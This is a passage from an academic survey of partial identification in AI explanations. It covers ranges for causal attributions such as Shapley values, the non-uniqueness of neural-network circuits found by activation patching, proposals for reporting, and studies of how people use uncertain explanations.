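The range is wider if the customer would get the bonus only because she took the course. The bonus's 3 points are then an indirect effect of the course and can be credited to either cause or split between them, so the course can receive anything from 2 to 10 points. The Shapley value now has two versions. It gives the course 4.5 points if removing the course leaves the bonus in place, and 6 if removing the course also removes the bonus, as it would in reality.

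Weitze proves that a rule has all four properties exactly when it gives each cause the full effect that cause produces alone and splits the joint effects in some proportion. This excludes last-touch attribution, a common marketing practice that gives the whole effect to the last advertisement a customer saw, even if that advertisement did nothing. The properties do not require an equal split, because Shapley's symmetry axiom is not among them. (Symmetry of Causal Changes has a similar name but concerns the link between the causes.) Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample to the SHAP paper's claim that its other axioms make symmetry unnecessary. Their model multiplies three yes-or-no features that are rarely 1. A method that introduces the features one at a time in a fixed order meets the other axioms and gives almost all the credit to the last feature, while Shapley's rule gives each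 a third.

Weitze calculated bounds for two published experiments. In the first, by Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008), people read a news story about immigration that focused on either Latino or European immigrants. The researchers then measured the readers' anxiety and their hostility towards immigrants. In the second, toddlers in Jamaica with stunted growth received a nutritional supplement, psychosocial stimulation, both or neither. In a 2014 follow-up, Gertler and colleagues recorded the adult earnings of 105 of the 129 participants.

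| Experiment and outcome | Cause | Lowest credit | Highest credit | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story: hostility (standard deviations) | Focus on Latino immigrants | 0.037 | 0.156 | 0.451 |
| | Anxiety | 0.295 | 0.413 | |
| Jamaica: logarithm of earnings | Stimulation | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.119 |
| | Supplement | −0.060 | −0.053 | |

In the news experiment, the credit given to the story's focus can vary by a factor of four depending on the rule. A researcher could play down the story's focus by choosing a rule near the lower end, where the estimate is not statistically different from zero, or emphasise it by choosing one near the upper end, where it is statistically significant. From Weitze's figures, the two versions of the Shapley value would give about 0.06 and 0.10. Under every rule, though, anxiety has a positive share, larger than that of the story's focus.

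In Jamaica the ranges are very narrow because the researchers assigned the two treatments independently, so neither could cause the other, and because the interaction between them was close to zero. The narrow range for stimulation shows that the choice of rule hardly matters, but the estimate is still uncertain because there were so few participants. Neither end of the range is significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

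### Ambiguous questions and unidentified answers

Weitze argues that attribution bounds are not an identified set, which contains all the answers to one question that are consistent with the data. The bounds cover the answers to many questions, one for each way of sharing the joint effects, and the data may determine every one of those answers. Even if the bank knew all four of the customer's outcomes exactly, the course's credit would still range from 2 to 7.

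The two kinds of range can also occur together. Suppose we know only that the customer's score would rise by between 8 and 12 points with both the course and the bonus.

| Credit for the course | Rise with both known to be 10 | Rise with both between 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Any split with the four properties | 2 to 7 | 2 to 9 |

The range from 3.5 to 5.5 comes from missing facts, and an experiment could reduce it to a single value. The range from 2 to 7 arises because the question does not specify how to share credit, so only choosing a rule for that can narrow it. If a bank reported only "2 to 9", readers could not tell whether to collect evidence or choose a rule, but labelling the two ranges separately would let them tell.

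The distinction matters for the third premise. When all the facts are known, reporting 4.5 for the course requires choosing a convention. When the rise could be anything from 8 to 12, it also requires assuming that the rise would be 10. That assumption may be false, whereas a convention is a choice that readers can accept or reject.

Weitze proves that no experiment can determine attribution bounds by itself, because some of their terms are cross-world quantities, such as what the outcome would be if the first cause were absent but the second occurred as it would have with the first present. These terms drop out if all the joint effects have the same sign on average. An experiment can then determine the bounds by randomising who is eligible for each treatment. Assigning the treatments directly would not work, since it would override the choices through which one cause leads to the other.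 Even then, the credit under a particular rule may depend on the cross-world terms, so the range can be easier to learn than some of the values in it.

The news experiment doesn't seem to meet that condition, because the estimated indirect effect is positive and the interactions are negative. Weitze instead assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both anxiety and hostility. If some people are both more anxious and more hostile for a reason the researchers didn't measure, the figures in the table are wrong, and readers can't tell this from the width of the ranges.

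### The case for an equal split

There is still a good case for dividing joint effects equally. The customer's outcomes give no reason to credit more of the extra 5 points to the course than to the bonus, or the reverse, and without such a reason, equal shares are the natural choice. Attribution bounds do not favor an equal split over the extremes, where one cause gets all 5 points.

A fixed convention also prevents the manipulation that worries Weitze. If every lender had to split joint effects equally, none could pick a rule that made an embarrassing feature look unimportant, and attributions from different lenders would be easier to compare. Weitze's objection to ad hoc choices doesn't apply to a rule that everyone knows in advance.

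Sometimes the bounds narrow the answer very little. Lee and colleagues mention a lawn that is wet because it rained while a sprinkler was on. Either would have been enough, so removing only one leaves the lawn wet. If a wet lawn counts as 1 and a dry one as 0, each cause can receive any value from 0 to 1. An equal split gives each ½, which reflects that the two are interchangeable.

Lee and colleagues average for a practical reason. To explain why a particular event happened, they compare the actual outcome with what it would have been for the same individual if a set of variables had taken the values of a randomly drawn case. They do this for every set of variables, and the number of sets doubles with each extra variable, so the full list of effects is too long to read. To summarise it, they add the variables one at a time and average each one's contribution over all possible orders, because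 different orders can give different answers. They call the results counterfactual Shapley values.

Lee and colleagues prove that these values meet three requirements. A variable that could not have affected the outcome gets zero, a variable gets a non-zero value whenever any method meeting the first requirement would give it one (with rare exceptions), and more unusual causes get more credit. The last requirement explains why people blame a forest fire on lightning and not on oxygen. They do not claim that only an equal average over orders meets these requirements. The first holds for any weighting of the orders, because a variable that can't affect the outcome contributes nothing in any of them.

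The convention doesn't settle whether the course gets 4.5 or 6 points when it leads to the bonus. It also depends on how the analyst counts causes. If she records the course as two sessions, both essential for the extra 5 points, three causes share those points instead of two. The sessions together then get two thirds of the 5 points, whereas the course as a whole got half. And a reader who is told that rain and the sprinkler each contributed ½ can't tell whether either alone was sufficient or both were necessary, because the split is the same in both cases.

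These are reasons to state the convention and, where joint effects are large, to report them separately, but they don't show that a single value under a stated convention is misleading. The convention does not settle facts that the data leave open. In a test on images of coloured handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues use the convention to define each attribution, averaging equally over the orders, and use error bars to show the bounds that the interventional data place on it.

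## Whether the mechanism inside a neural network can be identified

Access to a model's inputs shows what the program does with them, but not what would happen to an applicant whose income rose. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network seem to be in a stronger position, because they want to explain the network itself. They know its causal graph (the program's wiring) and its structural equations (the weights), and they can set any internal value and run the network again. They can even compute cross-world quantities, because they can run the same input through the network twice under different interventions. Full access should therefore guarantee a single correct explanation here if it does so anywhere.

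### Circuits, patching and causal abstraction

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm that these calculations carry out. An explanation usually combines a circuit, which is a subset of the neurons and connections thought to produce the behaviour, with an interpretation of what each part of the circuit represents.

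Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a component matters. Suppose a language model continues "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a version with other names, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the probability of "Mary" falls. Ablation is a cruder test that replaces the activation with zero or an average.

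Causal abstraction is a standard for judging whether a network implements a whole algorithm. It matches each variable in a simple algorithm to a group of neurons and requires that changing the variable affect the output in the same way as the matching change to the neurons. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such changes for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

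### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough that a computer could check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

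They searched in two directions. In the first search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

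The second search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two of the many logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. They found 159 matches between formulas and neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula. So the test did not determine which formula the network uses or where it computes the steps.

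They repeated the searches on networks of different sizes, each trained on a single logic gate. The table leaves out networks for which a search found nothing.

| Search | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median number, 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first, then interpretation | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first, then location | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

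A circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a separate circuit in these totals, so many of the explanations differ only slightly. Many circuits can also get XOR right because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added. However, the first search in the larger experiment missed some explanations because it skipped circuits that used most of the network.

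The implications of these results for large models are unclear. The number of explanations per gate fell as networks were trained on more gates at once, up to about four, so a model that performs many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit through the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

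### Why the weights do not settle the description

A fully known network can have several descriptions, even when its first layer has only two neurons. Suppose a network receives inputs $a$ and $b$, its first layer computes $h_1=2a+b$ and $h_2=a+2b$, and later layers use these values to compute the XOR of $a$ and $b$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
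| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both of these descriptions fit every row. In the first, we count $h_1$ as "on" when it is at least 1 and $h_2$ as "on" when it is 3. Then $h_1$ detects that at least one input is 1, $h_2$ detects that both are, and the network outputs 1 when only $h_1$ is on. In the second, we count each neuron as on when it is at least 2. Then $h_1$ copies $a$, $h_2$ copies $b$, and the later layers do all the computation.

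A researcher can tell the two descriptions apart by running the network on two zeros but setting $h_1$ to 1. The output should be 1 if $h_1$ detects that at least one input is 1, and 0 if $h_1$ copies $a$. The weights determine the output, so at most one description can pass this test. The weights determine the result of any test a researcher runs, but not which tests a description must pass to count as the mechanism.

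*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which redundancy causes the problem. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The table compares the network with three candidate circuits, each evaluated with the units outside it switched off.

| | Output without intervention | Output when $X=0$ and $A$ is set to 1 | Output when $X=0$ and $B$ is set to 1 |
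|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Same as $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | Same as $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | Same as $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | Same as $X$ | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's ordinary output, so that test alone is not enough to distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves two, and no general rule can separate these two, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. Only the circuit with both units passes when the test also includes the interventions in the last two columns.

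Uncertainty about a network's mechanism differs from uncertainty due to a hidden common cause because a researcher can run the missing test immediately. A bank can't go back and observe the same applicant under different circumstances. The effect of any exactly specified intervention on a network is point identified, because a researcher can measure it. A claim about the mechanism that goes beyond the interventions already tried is only partially identified. In a large network, the difficulty is knowing which interventions would distinguish the candidate mechanisms, since a backup pathway may be active only for certain inputs.

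Some descriptions may fit the evidence equally well even after every possible test. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Choosing between such descriptions is a matter of convention, as is splitting a joint effect equally between two causes.

### Evidence from language models

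Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but finding two different circuits that pass the same test is enough to show that the test does not identify a unique one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it preserves the model's performance on a task to within a chosen tolerance, and calls non-uniqueness strong when two faithful circuits have little overlap. It measures overlap as the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared connections score 0. Because of the tolerance, the set of faithful circuits resembles a set of near-optimal models.

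*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for small groups of components that can produce a single prediction. A search that started from randomly chosen components succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% for the standard starting point, and the groups it found were no larger. About a fifth of the time, the two searches found groups with no components in common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neurons that a typical explanation would report. Alternatives were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones, so the mechanism may be easier to identify for some behaviours than for others.

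There is also evidence that circuits can be stable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits for tracking objects in a text persisted through further training, and other work in which the coarse structure of circuits stayed similar across training and model size. But finding the same circuit repeatedly doesn't show that it is the only one, because a search method may keep returning the same one of many possible circuits.

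### How circuits change with the data and the method

In practice, researchers use software that scores each connection's importance and keeps the highest-scoring connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how stable the results are. They studied GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a later year.

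In GPT-2 small, a connection's patching score varied between inputs by about half its average size, even when calculated exactly. Faster methods estimate these scores from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. With the basic version of these methods, the variation often exceeded the average.

They then ran the whole procedure many times on altered data. The table gives averages over the models and tasks, but the last row excludes verb agreement.

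| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Inputs on which a circuit and the full model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Changing the settings could matter even more. On the date task, two versions of the method produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. These disagreed with one of the Llama models on 19% and 20% of inputs, respectively, but shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086).

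Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results could mean several circuits are equally good, but could also come from a small sample or a poor approximation. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. On the name task, circuits from the same Llama model disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more. Differences between bad circuits are weak evidence about whether several good ones exist. The study is better evidence that a single run of the software is unreliable. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

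Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how often two competent analysts would reach different conclusions about the same model. Mahale applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 small on the name task and varied seven choices: how to score connections, switch components off, alter the input, evaluate a circuit and set its size, as well as the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, which could include an account of a circuit.

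Of 15,840 planned combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour arises mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour arises mainly in early layers and involves many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it arises mainly in late layers and involves a few components.

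| Comparison | Chance that two analyses give different statements |
|---|---|
| Any two analyses | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation method | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with the statement naming only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits under the same conditions as the row above | 38.2% |

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, but with size held fixed, more than a quarter of pairs still place the behaviour in different layers. The discovered circuits do better than random ones, so they contain some information about the model.

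One reply is that the circuits look different but do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) draws this conclusion from language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale disputes it for the circuits in his study, because knowing which prompts one circuit got right gave almost no information about which ones another got right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the low kappa is weak evidence that the circuits do different jobs. The smallest circuits answered only about half of the prompts correctly, so they hardly reproduce the behaviour. The largest were right on about 95% of prompts and gave matching results on 92%, even though their few errors fell on different prompts.

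The study covers one model and one task. One of the seven scoring rules failed to run, and analyses were lost unevenly, so one evaluation method supplied about half of the remaining analyses instead of a quarter. A different mix of settings would change the 73.2%. This number measures how much defensible analyses disagree, which is what matters for an audit, but it isn't the size of an identified set, because many of the circuits don't fit the model well.

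### Proposals for reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons they were making. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems and that an explanation should count as an estimated parameter of a statistical model. A researcher would first choose the questions that the explanation must answer, the explanations she will consider, and a measure of error $D$. The error of an explanation $e$ is then its average over those questions:

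$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ \text{answer from }e)\bigr].$$

If one explanation has the lowest error, a researcher reports it with a measure of statistical uncertainty. If several tie, she reports them all. As long as at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set and dropping them can only enlarge it, so she can't make an explanation unique by testing it on fewer questions. She could make it unique by considering fewer candidates, but readers should then treat that restriction as an assumption.

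The paper also recommends comparing results with those from an untrained network. In one test, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer they did better than guessing, but not significantly better than the same classifiers applied to 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This comparison can expose a false discovery, but researchers can't use it to choose between two circuits that both work in the trained network.

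In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the estimand, the class of interventions that their evidence covers, and the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, the estimand is the average effect of that change on refusals. The experiment determines this effect for the prompts tested, but it does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might have the same effect. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

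Joshi and colleagues also say that claims about what a model would have done with the same prompt are largely unverifiable. This seems too strong when the claim specifies every activation to change, because anyone with access to the model can make those changes and observe the result. Their view is more reasonable for a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", which does not specify which activations would have been different.

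Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a disclosure rule modelled on economics. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions in a separate section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. For activation patching, an important assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway.

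To show the need for this rule, Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions. But the two people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. Lin and Liu's smaller audit of 10 papers is better evidence because it included searches of the main text. None of those papers had a dedicated section either, although six discussed some of their assumptions. Only one person coded them, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so we can't tell from this audit how common the omission is. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on that figure, since readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

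### What replaces an interval

An attribution is a number, so a report can give a range of attributions with only two end points. Circuits have no natural order, so a report on several circuits has to take another form.

The most complete option is to list the candidates. For the network with two redundant units, the report could say that either unit is enough, but the list for the XOR network would have 45,543 entries. A researcher could instead show a few circuits that differ as much as possible, along with the tests they passed and the tolerance she allowed. She would also have to say how she searched, because candidates the search missed may be quite different. Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score doesn't avoid the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the circuit with the better score reproduces the intact model's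 behaviour less well.

A shorter report would list only the components that all the candidate circuits share. This works well if the circuits have a common core and differ only in peripheral components. With redundant units, though, one minimal circuit contains only $A$ and the other only $B$, so they share nothing. A reader might conclude that neither unit matters, even though together they account for all of the behavior. Also listing the components that appear in at least one minimal circuit would prevent this mistake.

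Shared components can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits extracted separately for each example of a task have many components in common. Removing these components harms the model's performance on that task, but it harms performance on unrelated tasks about as much. Such components may be necessary for almost anything the model does, so listing them wouldn't explain a particular behaviour.

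Bounds on one component's effect are the most similar to the ranges for attributions. When $X$ is 1, switching off $A$ changes nothing if $B$ is working, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 if $B$ is already off. The effect of $A$ lies between 0 and 1 depending on the state of $B$, as with the rain and the sprinkler. Both end points are known exactly, so this range comes from the choice of comparison, not from missing evidence. The variance study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard gives another kind of range, the spread of a connection's score across inputs. That spread would exist even if every input had only one correct explanation.

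Reporting conclusions may be more useful than reporting components. For example, a researcher could check whether every candidate mechanism places a behaviour in the early layers, and report only what holds for all of them. Mahale would accept a statement for filing only if enough of the defensible analyses support it, at least 80% under his loosest standard. This share is easy to understand, but it isn't the probability that the statement is true, because it depends on which analyses someone chooses to include.

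### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Many researchers don't think these alternatives are a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool that succeeds if it predicts what a model will do or helps someone control it. Méloux and colleagues say that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation meets practical goals. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and co-authors, who judge interpretability methods by their performance on tasks chosen to represent an ultimate goal. For someone who only wants to predict the ordinary output of the network with redundant units, either one-unit circuit works perfectly, so reporting both adds nothing.

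Joshi and colleagues reply that an explanation's success on a test justifies confidence in other cases only if the test has ruled out explanations that fit the tested cases but would fail elsewhere. They point to edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and to classifiers of a model's activations that are accurate until the kind of text changes.

The same problem arises when someone uses an explanation to control a network. Suppose the redundant units produce a harmful behaviour, and an engineer who has seen only the circuit with $A$ switches $A$ off. She expects the behaviour to stop, but $B$ keeps it going. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing a component from a real network sometimes has no effect because other pathways compensate. The engineer's explanation predicted the output perfectly, but it didn't help her control the behaviour because nobody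 had tested the intervention she needed.

An explanation doesn't always have to be unique, because how much a researcher must identify depends on what she wants to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour may require only finding a group of related concepts together, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating them. If all the candidate circuits lead to the same prediction about the planned use, she can safely report any one of them for that purpose. If their predictions differ, she can run the intervention that would distinguish them, provided she can test it before deployment. In a large model, she will have found only some of the candidates, so agreement among them is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

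## Whether people are better served by a range

Someone who wants to control a neural network can often run a test to distinguish between the remaining explanations, but a loan applicant can't test how her life would have gone with a higher income, so she has to rely on what the bank tells her. The case for ranges depends on her being better off with a range than with a single value. She may not be, even when several values fit the evidence, because she could misread the range or be unable to use it.

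Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, proposes judging explanations by the decisions they improve. Developers would describe the choice someone faces, the unknown facts that determine the best option, and how they expect people to use the explanation. By this standard, attributions add nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has an applicant's features and the prediction, because they contain no further information about the outcome. They can still help real people, who may not see what the features imply.

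Hullman's ideal reasoner knows how likely each set of facts is. When a causal attribution is given as a range, the data don't determine those probabilities, so the usefulness of the range also depends on how a reader makes decisions without them.

### Ranges too wide to be useful

Some ranges rule out very little. Without assuming that interventions never change how people rank (comonotonicity), Gao and Zhao could conclude only that education explains between 5% and 94% of the variation in young adults' incomes. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) recalls presenting early work on bounds at a 1988 conference, where the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single number.

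Manski uses "incredible certitude" to mean exact findings that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but didn't give a range. Manski argues that people who take such a number as accurate won't see the need for further research, or for policies that hedge against error.

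Manski considers several defences of reporting a single value. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence for this, because people differ widely in how they deal with it. Another is that a single value saves effort. He accepts this but notes that it can also lead to a worse decision. A third is that an agreed figure helps people coordinate, as when both parties in Congress use the same cost estimate. He concludes that these defences apply at most in limited circumstances.

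Scientists also defend choosing one hypothesis because it is simpler. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. In the bank's case, the simplest assumption is that income and savings have no hidden common cause. This assumption makes the calculation easier, but its simplicity is not evidence about the influence of parents' wealth.

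Single values don't guarantee agreement either. Two analysts could reach different values for the refused applicant with a high income and low savings, even if both rule out hidden common causes. The attribution to income is +12 if the analyst assumes that income influences savings, but +7.5 if the analyst assumes that savings influence income. Manski calls such contradictory results "dueling certitudes". Reporting both values with their assumptions would show that the analysts disagree about causal direction.

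A wide range can also show how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. Under comonotonicity, education's share is about 5%, which makes it look unimportant. But the upper limit is 94%, so that conclusion may depend on the assumption. The limit isn't tight, so it may exaggerate this dependence.

Ranges can also help analysts decide what data to collect. Rahman and colleagues' method can show that more records of the same kind won't reveal whether an action helps, because both positive and negative effects would remain possible. This was true for the 400 borrowers who chose for themselves whether to take a budgeting course. To find out whether the course helps, the bank would need to record something new, such as parents' wealth, or assign the course at random.

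These replies are most convincing for readers who can commission research or wait for it. Manski writes mainly about public policy, where governments can do both. A loan applicant usually can't, and a range that excludes almost nothing may be useless to her.

A bank might avoid a wide range by answering a different question, as it does when it offers marginal attributions as advice on what to change. Manski describes researchers who do the same when they can't credibly estimate the quantity that matters and report an exact value for another one. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, makes a similar complaint about economists who estimate effects only for the groups that a quasi-experiment covers.

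### Studies of how people read ranges

*Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and found little evidence about how uncertainty affects people's trust and decisions. The most relevant experiments used ranges that did not arise from missing causal facts, so their results are only indirect evidence.

The closest study is *Show or Suppress?* by Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021). They asked people recruited online to act as wine inspectors. A system predicted each wine's quality from five chemical measurements, and the inspector decided whether to accept the wine. Two of the measurements were imprecise, which made their attributions uncertain. One version of the system showed each attribution as a single value, and another added a margin of error to each uncertain one. The analysis covered 131 people, who each used two of five versions and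 judged 15 wines with each.

Adding the margins increased the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. It made no significant difference to trust, confidence or the number of correct decisions (12.0 out of 15, compared with 12.6). A third version reduced the attributions to the imprecise measurements and increased those to the others. With this version, people made 13.9 correct decisions and trusted the system more.

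However, the system's prediction was on the right side of the threshold for every wine, so anything that encouraged people to follow it would have improved their results. The experiment couldn't detect whether a range makes people more careful when a single value would mislead them, which is the main benefit one would hope for. Reducing uncertain attributions would also be a poor response to missing causal facts, because not knowing how income affects savings, for example, is no reason to give income less credit.

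Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people as they used the system. Some looked only at the worst end of each range. One person thought the margins on the attributions made the final score less certain, although they only broke down an uncertainty the system already displayed. Another believed a wine's low vinegar content should count in its favour, but the attribution was −0.1 with a margin of 1.0. Because the margin allowed positive values, she treated the attribution as positive and raised her estimate of the wine's quality by 1 point. Outside knowledge can legitimately narrow a causal range in this way, but a reader can just as easily pick the value she prefers.

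More recent results are better for ranges, though of a different kind. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. They divided them into four groups:

- The first received no explanation.
- The second saw SHAP values.
- The third saw one set of changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by 50,000.
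- The fourth saw ranges of feature values that would have this effect.

Only the group that saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. It was also the only group significantly more willing to let the model make an estimate for them, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features.

Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the three types of explanation, though they conclude that ranges are superior. People who saw ranges were also no better at guessing what the model would predict. The study suggests that people without technical training can use explanations that contain ranges. Its ranges describe houses rather than uncertainty, so it doesn't test whether people understand that an attribution is uncertain.

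Even experts can be unsure what a range refers to. *FINCH* (2025) introduces a tool that displays how features interact and tests it on people with a lot of machine learning experience. One participant mistook uncertainty in the explanation for uncertainty in the model's prediction, although everyone understood the display in the end. A range's format can also make it hard to read. In a pilot for the wine study, many people struggled with violin plots, which show uncertainty as a shape, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with plain numbers.

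Research on uncertain predictions is more encouraging. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high information about uncertainty. They conclude that a moderate amount best helps people rely on a system when they should. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that people make better decisions with an estimate and a confidence interval than with an estimate alone.

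People used to confidence intervals may treat the middle of an identified set as the best estimate. Values near the middle of a confidence interval usually fit the data better than those near the ends, but all the values in an identified set fit equally well.

### Choosing between actions

Someone who understands a range still has to decide what to do. When accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge Award, Manski (2026) said that data and credible assumptions often do not show which of two policies is better. The choice is easy if the lowest possible effect of one exceeds the highest possible effect of the other. Otherwise, the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing between them.

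Suppose a bank can offer one of two courses to its borrowers. Course A raises the share who repay by between 0.1 and 0.3, and course B raises it by between 0 and 0.5. Any combination of the two effects is possible. If the bank compares the worst cases, it will choose A, which raises repayment by at least 0.1.

The bank might instead consider how much it could regret each choice. If it chooses A, it could miss out on as much as 0.4, because the effect of A might be 0.1 and the effect of B 0.5. If it chooses B, it could miss out on at most 0.3. To minimise its largest possible regret, the bank would therefore choose B.

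| Course | Worst effect | Largest regret | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 0.25 |

The data can't determine which rule to use. Comparing worst cases suits a bank that must avoid a course with no effect, while minimising regret suits one that also worries about missed opportunities.

Course B also has the higher midpoint, and this is no coincidence. Write $L$ and $U$ for the ends of each range. When the ranges overlap and the effects vary independently, B has the smaller maximum regret if

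$$U_A-L_B<U_B-L_A,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L_A+U_A<L_B+U_B.$$

B therefore has the higher midpoint. A bank that minimises regret between two such options needs only the midpoint of each, which favours single values. But methods that return a single value usually return something other than the midpoint. For instance, Gao and Zhao used comonotonicity and got the lowest value in each range. A bank that compares worst cases needs the lower ends. The full range lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

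The regrets can be smaller if the two effects depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose the effect of A is $0.1+0.2t$ and the effect of B is $0.5t$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The ranges are the same as before, but the largest regret is now 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. As with rankings of features, the bank should calculate bounds on the difference between the effects.

Unlike a single borrower, a bank with many borrowers can also spread its risk by offering both courses, a strategy that Manski calls diversification. If it sends a share $s$ of its borrowers to B and the rest to A, its largest possible regret is the greater of $0.4(1-s)$ and $0.3s$. This is smallest, at about 0.17, when $s$ is 4/7, or about 57%. If the bank assigns the courses at random, it will also learn which one works better.

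### Advice on reversing a refusal

Researchers use "recourse" to mean changes a person could make to get a different decision. The earlier applicant with a low income and low savings scores 30 and needs 50. High savings alone would get her the loan, but a better-paid job would do so only if she then saved more.

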